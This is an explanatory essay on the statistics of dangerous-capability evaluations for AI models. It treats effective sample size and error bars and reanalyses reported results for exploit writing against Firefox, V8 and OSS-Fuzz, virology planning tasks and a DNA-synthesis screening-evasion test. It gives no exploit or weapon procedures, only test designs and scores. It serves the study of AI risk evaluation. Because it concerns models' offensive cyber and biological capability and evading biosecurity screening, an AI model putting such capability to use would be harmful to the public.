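# How published dangerous-capability results report tasks, attempts and uncertainty

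## Tasks, attempts and effective sample size

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as exploiting a flaw in widely used software or helping someone make a biological weapon. It concerns what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. A model that can write an exploit might still refuse every request for one, so evaluators often test a version of the model without its trained refusals.

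Most results appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model (some companies call them model cards or model reports). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company tests each model against risk thresholds set in its own policies, publishes the results in the card, and periodically publishes a separate risk report covering all its models. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate pages for the evaluations behind OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds. Outside evaluators also publish results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) summarised the tests it ran on the same OpenAI model's biological capabilities and safeguards in the weeks before release.

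Developers use these results to make decisions. For example, Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its CB-2 threshold, which concerns a model that could replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Such a claim relies on the model failing at tasks, or failing often enough, so its strength depends on how many tasks the model attempted and how many times it attempted them. Some of the evidence has no such count. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, says that most of the CB-2 decision depends on red-teaming, in which people test the model by hand and judge its responses. But much of the published evidence is a percentage with an error bar, and how much weight it deserves can be calculated.

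### The basic terms

A task is one distinct problem in a test suite, such as a vulnerability to exploit or a question to answer. An attempt, also called a trial, run or rollout, is one independent run of the model on one task. Language models generate their output partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another under the same conditions. The per-task outcome is the number of successes and attempts for each task (for example, 7 of 10 on one task and 0 of 10 on another), as opposed to a total or an average over the suite.

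Each attempt must be independent of the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, basing each one on the reply to the last. These count as one trial because the probes build on each other. A second trial would require starting from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

Many reports give success rates as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. If the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, then pass@k for that task is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a 30% chance per attempt becomes a 97% chance over ten attempts. Larger values of k suit threats in which an attacker can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked. This is often true of software exploits and much less often of laboratory biology.

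The standard error of an estimate is the typical distance by which it would miss if someone repeated the whole study many times. For a success rate $\hat p$ from n independent attempts it is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated studies, it contains the true value 95% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual recipe, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. (With few tasks, or rates close to 0 or 100%, the recipe breaks down and statisticians use other intervals.)

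The calculation is routine except for the choice of n. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but ten attempts at one task are not independent evidence about performance beyond that task.

### What a repeated attempt is worth

A suite of T tasks with m attempts at each has a nominal sample size of Tm. If a model has already solved a task nine times out of nine, a tenth success is almost certain, so another attempt adds almost nothing to an estimate of how well the model writes exploits in general. A first attempt at a new task would add far more.

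How much more depends on the intraclass correlation (ρ), the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between tasks. It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard for the model, so that outcomes vary only by chance, and 1 if the model either always or never solves each task, so that outcomes vary only from task to task.

The effective sample size follows in a few lines. Call the variance between tasks $\sigma_b^2$ and the variance between attempts at the same task $\sigma_w^2$. The average over the suite then has variance

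$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Tm},$$

which is the decomposition that Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use for AI agents. More attempts per task shrink the second term and leave the first alone. For pass-or-fail outcomes the two variances add up to $p(1-p)$, and ρ is $\sigma_b^2$ divided by that sum. Substituting, the variance becomes

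$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{Tm}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr).$$

The first factor is what Tm independent attempts would give. The bracket, which statisticians call the design effect, is the penalty for repeating tasks. Dividing the nominal size by it gives the number of independent attempts that would have the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Tm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

At ρ = 0, the bracket is 1 and the effective size is the full Tm. At ρ = 1, the bracket is m and the effective size falls to T, as if the evaluators had run each task only once. The formula long predates language models, and Kaur calls it the standard correction. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies it to repeated comparisons of AI coding runs.

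The effective sample size also has a ceiling of T/ρ, which it approaches as m grows. With ρ at 0.5, twenty tasks can never give an effective size above 40, however many times evaluators run each one. Miller gives the example of a suite whose tasks have success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a ρ of one third. Running two attempts per task instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and running four cuts it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

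Mustahsan and colleagues measured ρ on two public benchmarks, mostly with 64 trials per question. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tool use and several steps of reasoning, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions, of which it answered 6.6% correctly, and the highest from GPT-5 on easier ones. On FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. Neither benchmark tests a dangerous capability and both models are now old, so these values are only a guide. For twenty tasks with ten attempts each, the GAIA range would give an effective sample size of 25 to 54, compared with a nominal 200.

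Other kinds of repetition can add even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, when a language model graded the same item ten times, the ten ratings carried the information of 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and the prompt. Grading an answer differs from attempting a task, so there is no reason to expect the same ρ for both. But the effective sample size is calculated the same way, and in both cases it would be a mistake to count ten repetitions as ten independent observations.

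Mustahsan and colleagues consider a high ρ desirable because it means the agent behaves consistently. They compare two evaluations with the same 73% accuracy and prefer the one with a ρ of 0.66 to the one with a ρ of 0.30. But the more consistent the agent is, the less evidence repeated attempts at the same task add. With ten attempts per task, the first evaluation gets the equivalent of 1.4 independent attempts from each task, and the second gets 2.7.

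The practical advice is to add tasks before adding attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks forty times each. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often can't follow this advice, because experts need a long time to turn a realistic exploit or laboratory protocol into a gradable task, while another run needs only computing time. We would therefore expect small suites with many attempts, and this is the design in which the nominal sample size most overstates the effective one.

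### Twenty tasks, sixty successes

Suppose a system card states that a model attempted twenty exploit-writing tasks ten times each and succeeded in 60 of the 200 attempts, a rate of 30%. If the model solved six of the tasks on every attempt and never solved the other fourteen, then ρ is 1, the effective sample size is 20, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/20}$, or about 10 percentage points. The 95% interval then runs from roughly 10% to 50%.

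Alternatively, the model may have had a 30% chance of success on every attempt at every task. The number of successes per task would then vary by chance alone around three in ten, mostly between one and five. The printed average is the same as in the first case, but ρ is 0, the effective sample size is 200, the standard error is about 3 points, and the interval runs from roughly 24% to 36%.

Real suites tend to fall somewhere in between. The middle row of the table shows a made-up example in which the model always solves two tasks, solves four 60% of the time, four 30% of the time and four 10% of the time, and never solves the remaining six. The average solve rate is again 30%.

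| Pattern behind the 30% | ρ | Effective size | Standard error, wider kind of task | Standard error, these twenty tasks only | Average pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks always, fourteen never | 1 | 20 | 10 points | 0 | 30% |
| Mixture | 0.49 | 37 | 7.5 points | 2.3 points | 62% |
| Every task 30% of the time | 0 | 200 | 3 points | 3 points | 97% |

The last column shows that models with the same 30% success rate can have very different pass@k results. A model with the first pattern gains nothing from more attempts, while a model with the last would complete nearly every task if an attacker let it run ten times. That difference matters to anyone worried about misuse. Readers can infer something about how successes are spread over tasks from a report that gives both pass@1 and pass@10, but not enough to reconstruct the distribution. A report that gives only pass@10, computed from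 ten attempts per task, reduces each task to a single yes or no, so its 200 attempts become twenty observations.

### Which claim the error bar belongs to

The table has two columns of standard errors because "the model succeeds 30% of the time" can mean two things. A fixed-suite estimate is the model's success rate on exactly the tasks tested, while a task-population estimate is its success rate on the wider class of tasks from which those were sampled.

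For the fixed suite, the twenty tasks are always the same, so only variation between attempts matters and the term $\sigma_b^2/T$ drops out of the variance. Both terms count when estimating for the task population, because another evaluator might have picked twenty easier or harder tasks. The effective sample size defined above applies to the task population.

In the twenty-task example, which result is more uncertain can depend on whether the claim is about the suite or the wider population. When six tasks are always solved and fourteen never are, the standard error is 10 points for the wider population's average, but the estimated standard error for the suite's average is zero because every attempt at a given task had the same outcome. That zero slightly understates the uncertainty, since ten failures in ten attempts are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 26% on that task.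 When the success rate is 30% on every task, the two standard errors are equal.

*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of publication AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. NIST compared methods of estimating both, using the results of 22 language models on three public benchmarks. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider, as they should be, so some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An interval calculated by dividing the spread of results across questions by the square root of the number of questions is valid for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide for benchmark accuracy.

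The opposite mistake is more worrying in a safety report because it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. An analyst who pools all 200 attempts and calculates the standard error with n = 200 will get a standard error of 3 points, whichever pattern produced the data. Miller warns against this because several answers to the same question are not independent draws. The mistake is easy to make, and Mustahsan and colleagues report a pooled standard error a few pages before the variance decomposition that shows what is wrong with it.

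Error bars produced by the same statistical method can support different claims. Many reports use a bootstrap, which redraws samples from the observed data, with replacement, and measures how much the average varies across redraws. For the data with six solved tasks, a bootstrap that redraws whole tasks gives a standard error of about 10 points, one that redraws from the pool of 200 attempts gives about 3, and one that redraws attempts within each task gives zero. A figure caption in the Mythos 5.1 card describes the scores on a virology test and a DNA-screening test as means "across all trials (bootstrap 95% CI)". Anthropic does not specify in the caption whether it redrew trials or tasks, so a reader cannot interpret the bars.

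It seems that a dangerous-capability report should usually make the wider claim, which covers tasks similar to those in the suite as well as the suite itself. Twenty practice exploits matter because software that people use contains thousands of similar flaws. A threshold like CB-2 is about a kind of work, and a score on a fixed suite is relevant to it only on the assumption that the suite resembles that work. A narrower claim is sometimes enough. One working exploit for a serious, previously unknown flaw proves that the model can produce one, with no need for sampling theory. A fixed-suite comparison may also be enough for a developer who wants to know whether a new model beats the old one on the same suite.

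The wider claim depends on Miller's assumption that the questions were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite population of questions. Evaluators choose exploit or virology tasks that they can build, grade and legally run, rather than sampling them at random. A task-population standard error accounts for the variation from random sampling, but not for the bias in a suite that leans consistently towards easy or artificial problems. It is better read as a lower limit on the total uncertainty.

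Evaluators can't estimate ρ from a null result, in which the model never showed the capability or harm they looked for. If the model fails all 200 attempts, the outcomes don't vary, and the effective sample size could be anything from 20 to 200. If the model's true success rate over the wider population of tasks were 1%, it would still fail all 200 attempts about 13% of the time if the attempts were independent. If attempts on the same task always had the same outcome, it would do so about 82% of the time, and the null result would be hardly any evidence against a 1% success rate. The evaluators would need to take a value of ρ from elsewhere, perhaps from a stronger model on the same tasks, or assume the worst case, an effective sample size of 20.

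### What a report has to print

Kaur examined Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a test of harmful responses. The test measures a tendency rather than a capability, but the counting problem is the same. Four of the 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number that were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what users would encounter. Kaur also made a preliminary check of nine public disclosures from frontier developers. Only one result in them included both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and none of the nine disclosures gave the information on dependence that a reader would need to interpret it.

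To recover the effective sample size, a reader needs four things:

- The number of tasks, T. A total of attempts is no substitute, because 200 attempts could be 200 tasks or two.
- The number of attempts at each task, m, including any tasks that got more or fewer than the rest, and whether the evaluators dropped or reran any attempts.
- The per-task outcomes, as successes out of attempts.
- Any grouping of related tasks, such as several exploits for the same program or several questions about the same virus.

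With the first three, a reader doesn't have to estimate ρ. If each task had the same number of attempts, the reader can take the standard deviation of the per-task success rates and divide it by $\sqrt{T}$ to get the task-population standard error. Miller recommends this method for resampled answers. Dividing $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ by the square of that standard error gives the effective sample size. On the twenty-task data, the result is about 20 for the first pattern and about 200 for the last, apart from small-sample noise.

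The fourth item is the easiest to forget. The argument about attempts within a task also applies to tasks within a group. If the twenty exploits are four variations on each of five flaws, and the model gets either all four variations or none, the suite holds five independent pieces of evidence and the standard error is about 20 points. Much weaker dependence can also matter. In Kaur's example, a benchmark's prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, which reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one. Clustered standard errors can correct for this only if the analyst knows which tasks belong together, and an outsider can rarely guess that from a list of task names.

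A developer may have good reasons not to publish the tasks, since a detailed virology problem can itself be hazardous. The four items can be reported without them, in a table with rows labelled task 1 to task 20 and a group letter and two whole numbers in each row. If even that is too much to publish, the developer can follow Kaur's reporting template and give the number of generations per prompt, an estimate of ρ and the resulting effective size. The evaluators can compute all of these from records they already hold.

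## Anthropic's exploit-development results in 2026

Several of Anthropic's 2026 publications report how often its models turned flaws in real software into working exploits. A full exploit in these tests achieves arbitrary code execution, meaning the target program runs instructions chosen by the attacker. Anthropic mostly reports totals, and how informative a total is depends on the design of the test.

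### Firefox 147: 250 trials and two bugs

Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found a set of crashes in Firefox 147, and Mozilla fixed the underlying bugs in Firefox 148. Anthropic then turned the crashes into a test. The model being tested receives the crashes, sorted into 50 categories, and a copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox and other defences. It must write an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another directory. Each prompt names one category as a starting point, and Anthropic runs five trials per category, 250 in all. A trial scores 1 for a full exploit, 0.5 for partial control of the program and 0 for no progress.

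| Model | Release | Full exploits, of 250 | At least partial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 181 (72.4%) | 84.0% |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 221 (88.4%) | 90.0% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 131 (52.4%) | 87.2% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 245 (98.0%) | at least 98.0% |

The last three rows come from the September card, in which Anthropic compares Mythos 5.1 with the two earlier models. The percentages for Mythos Preview come from *Firefox 147*, an outside summary of the charts in that model's card. They match the counts from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which reported 181 working exploits and 29 more cases of partial control.

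If the 250 trials were independent, the Mythos Preview result would have a standard error of 2.8 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 67% to 78%. A more careful reader might treat the 50 categories as the tasks and put the effective sample size between 50 and 250. Neither calculation accounts for Anthropic's finding that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever category it started from.

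This is possible because the model can see the whole set of crashes in every trial, and part of its task is to pick the one most worth developing. Mythos Preview was good at picking, so it made the same choice from 50 different starting points.

Anthropic then ran the test again without the crashes from those two bugs. The rate of full code execution fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, which is 11 exploits if there were again 250 trials. The model still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of trials, compared with 84.0% before. Across both versions of the test, it used four distinct bugs to achieve code execution.

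How much evidence the 250 trials provide depends on the claim. If the claim is that Mythos Preview can exploit this particular collection of crashes about 72% of the time, all 250 trials count and the small standard error is fine. For a claim about browser bugs in general, the bug is a better unit than the trial, and the model exploited two bugs reliably and at least two others occasionally. The card doesn't give the number of distinct bugs behind the 50 categories, so readers can't calculate a rate per bug. When Anthropic deliberately removed the two most exploitable bugs, the success rate fell by 68 points, which is 24 times the pooled standard error of 2.8 points. Swapping bugs at random would probably change the rate less, but the standard error clearly doesn't account for the choice of bugs.

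Applying the formula for effective sample size to the crash categories would not have revealed this. If the starting category makes no difference, the success rate is about the same in all 50 categories, so the intraclass correlation (ρ) is near 0 and the effective sample size comes out near 250. The categories would look equally hard, but only because they are nearly the same task. Even with a complete table of outcomes by category, a reader could get the wrong effective sample size unless the table also listed the bug used.

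The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, also suggest that the crashes are not independent tasks. Removing the two bugs raised its rate of at least partial control from 4.4% to 12.0%. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 also identified the two bugs as the best candidates, failed to exploit them, and did better once it had to try others. If that's right, its result on one bug depended on which others were in the set.

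One argument for the original design is that an attacker needs only one way in and will choose the easiest bug available, so a test that lets the model choose is closer to the real threat than one that assigns it a bug. But the natural unit of analysis is then a whole browser version with all its bugs, and the test includes only one version.

Another benchmark, ExploitGym, avoids the problem by checking which flaw the model used. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's run of Mythos Preview on the benchmark's 898 known vulnerabilities. The model broke into 226 of the targets, but an AI judge found that only 157 of these exploits used the intended vulnerability. Counting only those 157 keeps the tasks distinct but makes the result depend on the judge. In the September card, which uses an 869-task version, each model judges its own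 exploits.

The September card repeats the description of the Firefox test but omits the check with the two bugs removed. That check matters more for Mythos 5.1 than it did for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1's 245 exploits out of 250 give an interval of about 95% to 99% for this set of crashes, and its lead over Mythos 5 is more than four standard errors, so it is almost certainly more reliable on the set. But the improvement could come entirely from exploiting the same two bugs more consistently, since a model that did so every time would score 100% even if it could exploit nothing else. Mythos Preview scored only 5% with those bugs removed, so that version of the test leaves much more room to measure whether later models can exploit a wider range of flaws.

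Anthropic has also reported a Firefox result by patch. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test on vulnerabilities that became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos built 8 working exploits across 18 Firefox security patches. If each exploit was for a different patch, the rate is 44%, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 66%. That interval is about four times as wide as the one from 250 pooled trials, but it is a better guide to how the model would do on the next patch.

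### ExploitBench: what a total allows

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, with a different bug for each task. The model gets a vulnerable build of V8 with its standard defences switched on, the patch that fixes the bug, and 300 turns to write an exploit. Automatic graders check for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code up to full code execution.

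For the September card, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on each bug ten times, five in each of two conditions. In the plain condition, the model made one uninterrupted attempt. In the other, called AutoNudge, the test software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early without a full exploit. Of the 410 runs, 222 (54%) ended in full code execution.

The card doesn't break down the 222 successes by bug. Each bug can account for at most ten, so 22 bugs could account for only 220, and the model must have exploited at least 23. It may have exploited all 41. In general, if a model has S successes over T tasks with m attempts each, it solved at least S/m tasks at least once, rounded up. The number of tasks it solved on every attempt is at most S/m, rounded down, and at least $S-T(m-1)$, or zero if that is negative.

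The effective sample size is between about 41, if the successes are concentrated in as few bugs as possible, and 410, if every bug has the same chance of success.

| ExploitBench, 222 of 410 | Successes packed together | Successes spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs exploited at least once | 23 | 41 |
| Bugs exploited in all ten runs | 22 | 0 |
| Effective sample size | about 41 | 410 |
| 95% margin around 54% | 15 points | 5 points |

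The wider margin is about three times the narrower one because their ratio is the square root of the number of attempts per task. The two margins differ by a factor of 2.2 with five attempts per task and 3.2 with ten. Running more attempts without publishing per-task outcomes therefore leaves readers less sure how wide the error bar should be.

A total of 0% or 100% reveals the outcome of every attempt but leaves ρ unknown. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reports that the model solved all 35 challenges it was given from the Cybench benchmark in each of ten attempts. At 95% confidence, this result rules out success rates below about 92% on similar challenges if the effective sample size is 35, or below about 99% if it is 350.

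Evidence from another model can narrow the range for ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley report that Mythos Preview, with three runs per bug in the plain condition, achieved full code execution at least once on 18 of the 41 bugs. The median among those 18 was two successes in three runs, and one bug was exploited in all three. The total was therefore between 29 and 44 successes in 123 runs. Applying the usual analysis-of-variance formula to the possible arrangements of those successes gives a ρ between about 0.24 and 0.65. If Mythos 5.1 had a ρ in that range, its 410 runs would provide as much information as roughly 60 to 130 independent runs, and the margin would be about 9 to 13 points.

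This estimate of ρ comes from an older, weaker model, and it is fairly imprecise because it is based on 41 bugs with three runs each. Still, it makes both ends of the table look unlikely. For a reader who wants a single number, 54%, give or take 11 points, is a reasonable choice.

The figure of 222 also combines results with and without prompting. Lee and Brumley kept these separate because some models respond to prompting and others don't, so a combined score would mix capability with instruction-following. In their tests, prompting raised the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 reached an intermediate stage from 13 to 22, but lowered it from 16 to 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mythos Preview exploited 18 bugs without prompting and 16 with it.

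Cheng and colleagues also combine the conditions, counting 21 bugs that Mythos Preview exploited in at least one. If all three counts come from the same runs, the model exploited 13 bugs in both conditions, five only in the plain condition and three only with prompting. With three runs per condition, chance could produce much of this difference. Pooling conditions can therefore raise the count of exploited bugs even when the second condition doesn't make the model better.

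For Mythos 5.1, the pooled total doesn't show how many exploits each condition produced. Each condition had 205 runs, so the plain condition could in principle have produced anywhere from 17 to 205 of the exploits. Anthropic does report the average number of capabilities per run for each condition, 11.80 in the plain condition and 12.61 with AutoNudge prompting. The gap is small, so the two exploit rates are probably close, but reporting both would have removed the doubt. The AutoNudge rate is arguably more relevant to misuse, because an attacker can easily write a script that tells a model to keep going.

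Lee and Brumley have published their code and all transcripts from the eight publicly available models they tested, so anyone can recount those results bug by bug. But these models produced almost no full exploits. Only GPT-5.5 achieved full code execution on any bug, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own software. The release doesn't include transcripts from Mythos Preview, the only model with enough successes for their distribution across bugs to matter. For Mythos 5.1, a table of 41 rows with a number from 0 to 5 for each condition would show that distribution, and since the bugs are public and patched, publishing it seems unlikely to do harm.

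The total implies that Mythos 5.1 exploited at least 23 bugs, even if its successes were concentrated in as few bugs as possible, compared with 21 for Mythos Preview. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Mythos 5.1 had ten runs at each bug and Mythos Preview had six.

All 41 bugs are in the same engine, V8, so they may not count as 41 separate pieces of evidence. The type of bug made a large difference for the publicly available models, which got furthest on bugs in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a low-level code format for web pages, and made little headway with bugs in its compiler. Mythos Preview's 18 successes included both kinds, along with nine bugs from an older group, and Lee and Brumley conclude that the type of bug mattered much less for it. This is some evidence that counting the bugs separately is about right for the strongest models. Extending the result to software other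 than V8 would still need a separate argument, because the error bars don't cover that uncertainty.

### OSS-Fuzz: targets, trials and projects

Anthropic's third test has far more tasks. It draws on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to find crashes. Each program has one or more entry points, where the test inputs go in. The model gets an entry point in fully patched software, with no hint about where a flaw might be, and has to find a vulnerability and develop it as far as it can. Scores run from 0.2 for a memory-safety crash to 1.0 for taking control of the program's execution.

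The version in the September card uses roughly 830 entry points from 228 projects. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 reached the top score "on 17 targets", while Mythos 5 and Opus 5 reached it "in 13 and 4 trials". The company calls this a step up in exploit development.

The number of successful trials equals the number of targets if each model made one attempt per entry point, but the card doesn't give the number of attempts. If there were five per entry point, as in the Firefox test, the 13 successful trials for Mythos 5 could represent anywhere from three to 13 targets. The 17 targets for Mythos 5.1 would be a large improvement over three but a modest one over 13. Those 17 targets could likewise represent anywhere from 17 to 85 successful trials.

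If each model made one attempt at each target, which is the simplest reading, the top-score rates are about 2.0% for Mythos 5.1, 1.6% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% for Opus 5. The difference between Mythos 5.1's 17 top scores and Mythos 5's 13 could easily be due to chance. Even if Mythos 5.1 succeeded on all 13 of the older model's targets plus four more, the case most favourable to it, a standard test for paired results gives a p-value of 0.125. The lead over Opus 5 is much more convincing, and it fits with the July card for Opus 5, in which Anthropic describes that model as substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities.

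The grouping of entry points by project weakens all of these comparisons. Projects have 3.6 entry points on average, and those in the same project often lead into the same code, so one flaw in a shared component could produce top scores at several of them. The 17 targets might belong to 17 projects or to only a handful. If they belong to a handful, the lead over Opus 5 might reflect only a few flaws. Anthropic could resolve this by reporting the number of distinct projects, or preferably distinct flaws, alongside the 17.

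The effect of correlated trials is easier to calculate for scores above zero, the more common outcome. Mythos 5.1 scored above zero in 78.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Opus 5. With 830 independent trials, the margin on each figure would be about 2.8 points. If every entry point in a project gave the same result and projects were equal in size, the effective sample size would be 228 and the margin 5.3 points. The three models are within 1.3 points of each other, so Anthropic's conclusion that they are roughly equal at finding vulnerabilities holds in both cases.

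The suite has also changed. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team described the Mythos Preview results as coming from runs against roughly a thousand open-source repositories from OSS-Fuzz. The September version has 228 projects, and Anthropic selected entry points with an already known crashing input. Rates from the two versions therefore can't be compared, and neither version's rate describes open-source software as a whole.

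### Dollar totals and percentage gains

Some of Anthropic's results omit even the total number of successes. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that real attackers had exploited in 2026. They gave each model eight attempts per contract in a simulation and added up the money it could have stolen. Mythos Preview's total was $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-highest model's.

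Here the text gives some of the per-task outcomes. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts at least once, and no other model did. Only one other model exploited a contract called truebit, and no other model exploited one called makina. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap in revenue largely to Mythos Preview's success on all 12 contracts. Much of the $15 million may therefore depend on one or two contracts, and a different set of 12 could have produced a very different gap.

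Anthropic's chart has a 90% confidence band, calculated by resampling pairs of models and revenues rather than contracts. The band therefore measures uncertainty in the growth trend from one model to the next, not uncertainty from the choice of contracts.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the series. The comparison reported in the press comes from another internal test, CVE Rediscovery, which measures finding vulnerabilities rather than exploiting them. *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the launch, reports that Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 and 10.2% more than Opus 5.5.

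A percentage gain is hard to interpret without the underlying counts. Suppose the older model found 90 vulnerabilities and the newer one 103, and treat the two counts as independent. The gain is 14.4%, but the difference of 13 is smaller than its standard error of about 14. The older model would need to have found about 400 vulnerabilities for a 14.4% gain to be clearly distinguishable from chance. That number would be lower if both models were tested on the same vulnerabilities, and higher if several vulnerabilities came from the same program.

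## Anthropic's biology and AI-research results, with few tasks near a threshold

Some of Anthropic's biology tests have only one or two tasks, while its exploit tests have at least a dozen each. The company compares scores on these biology tests with thresholds it set in advance. The September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, for example, reports a score of 0.81 on a single task, against a threshold of 0.80.

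### Two virology tasks and a threshold of 0.80

The two long-form virology tasks test whether a model working as an agent can plan a complex laboratory process from start to finish. They relate to CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic calls a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on the first task and 0.87 on the second.

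The September card doesn't give the number of attempts and refers readers to earlier cards. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic labels both scores "max of 5", meaning the best of five attempts. In the card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic uses that label for the first task and "pass@5" for the second, although pass@5 normally describes pass-or-fail outcomes. Both cards also give the highest score across several snapshots of each model. The September scores are probably the best of five attempts too, but readers can't confirm this.

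Taking the best attempt makes sense for finding the upper limit of what a model can do, but the score then depends on the number of attempts. If scores on a task vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of five will be about 0.06 above the average, so a reported 0.81 would correspond to a typical attempt of about 0.75. Running ten attempts instead of five would raise the expected best score by another 0.02, which is twice the margin by which Mythos 5.1 passed on the first task.

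Results for earlier models give a rough idea of the noise. The table lists five models in order of release with their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions with images.

| Model | Virology task 1 | Virology task 2 | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.845 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
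| Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

VCT scores rose steadily while scores on the first virology task mostly fell. Sonnet 4.5 seems unlikely to be the best of the five models at planning this kind of work, so much of the variation on that task is probably due to chance or quirks of grading. The five scores have a standard deviation of about 0.04, four times the gap between 0.81 and 0.80. Anthropic has also described differences this small imprecisely. It described Opus 4.6's 0.79 as "at" the threshold, and Opus 4.5's 0.845 as exceeding Sonnet 4.5's 0.89.

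More attempts would settle how well Mythos 5.1 does on these two tasks, but would barely help with the wider claim. The average of 0.81 and 0.87 is 0.84, with a standard error of 0.03. With only two observations, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from 0.46 to beyond the maximum score of 1. That interval overlaps all three ranges Anthropic used in the earlier cards: below 0.50, which it treated as ruling out the capability; 0.50 to 0.80, which called for more testing; and above 0.80, which it treated as a positive sign of the capability.

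Two tasks can still be informative if they are bottlenecks. If making the weapon required a certain step, and a well-prompted model reliably failed at it, that failure would be good evidence against the capability. Success on one step is much weaker evidence for the capability, because the model might still fail at other steps. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between rule-out and rule-in tests, and notes that passing a rule-out test only means the test can no longer rule out the capability. The 0.01 matters little here because Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities.

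The threshold for a test can also change between reports. SecureBio's DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion test has ten targets and five grading criteria. The Opus 4.5 card set the threshold at success on one target against multiple screening methods. In April 2026, Anthropic defined "high concern" as evading every screening method for at least one target. By September, high concern required success on all ten targets against all methods, and even low concern required success on all ten against at least one method.

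Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria only once, for one target. That is far below the September thresholds but might have met the original one. Readers can't check whether it did, because the card doesn't give the number of attempts or the number of screening methods the design evaded. Anthropic doubts that the test predicts real-world success and plans to drop it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

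On the VCT, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with 0.59 for Mythos 5 and 0.55 for Opus 5. Anthropic's biology section doesn't give the number of questions, but the *Biological weapons development* page on TakeOverBench, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists 322. With one attempt per question, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.58\times0.42/322}$, or 2.75 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 58% plus or minus 5.4 points.

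Anthropic's threshold for this test is 0.221, the average score of human experts. Mythos 5.1 scored 13 standard errors above it, and its score would be clearly above the threshold even with only ten independent questions. Uncertainty in the model's score therefore matters far less here than on the virology tasks.

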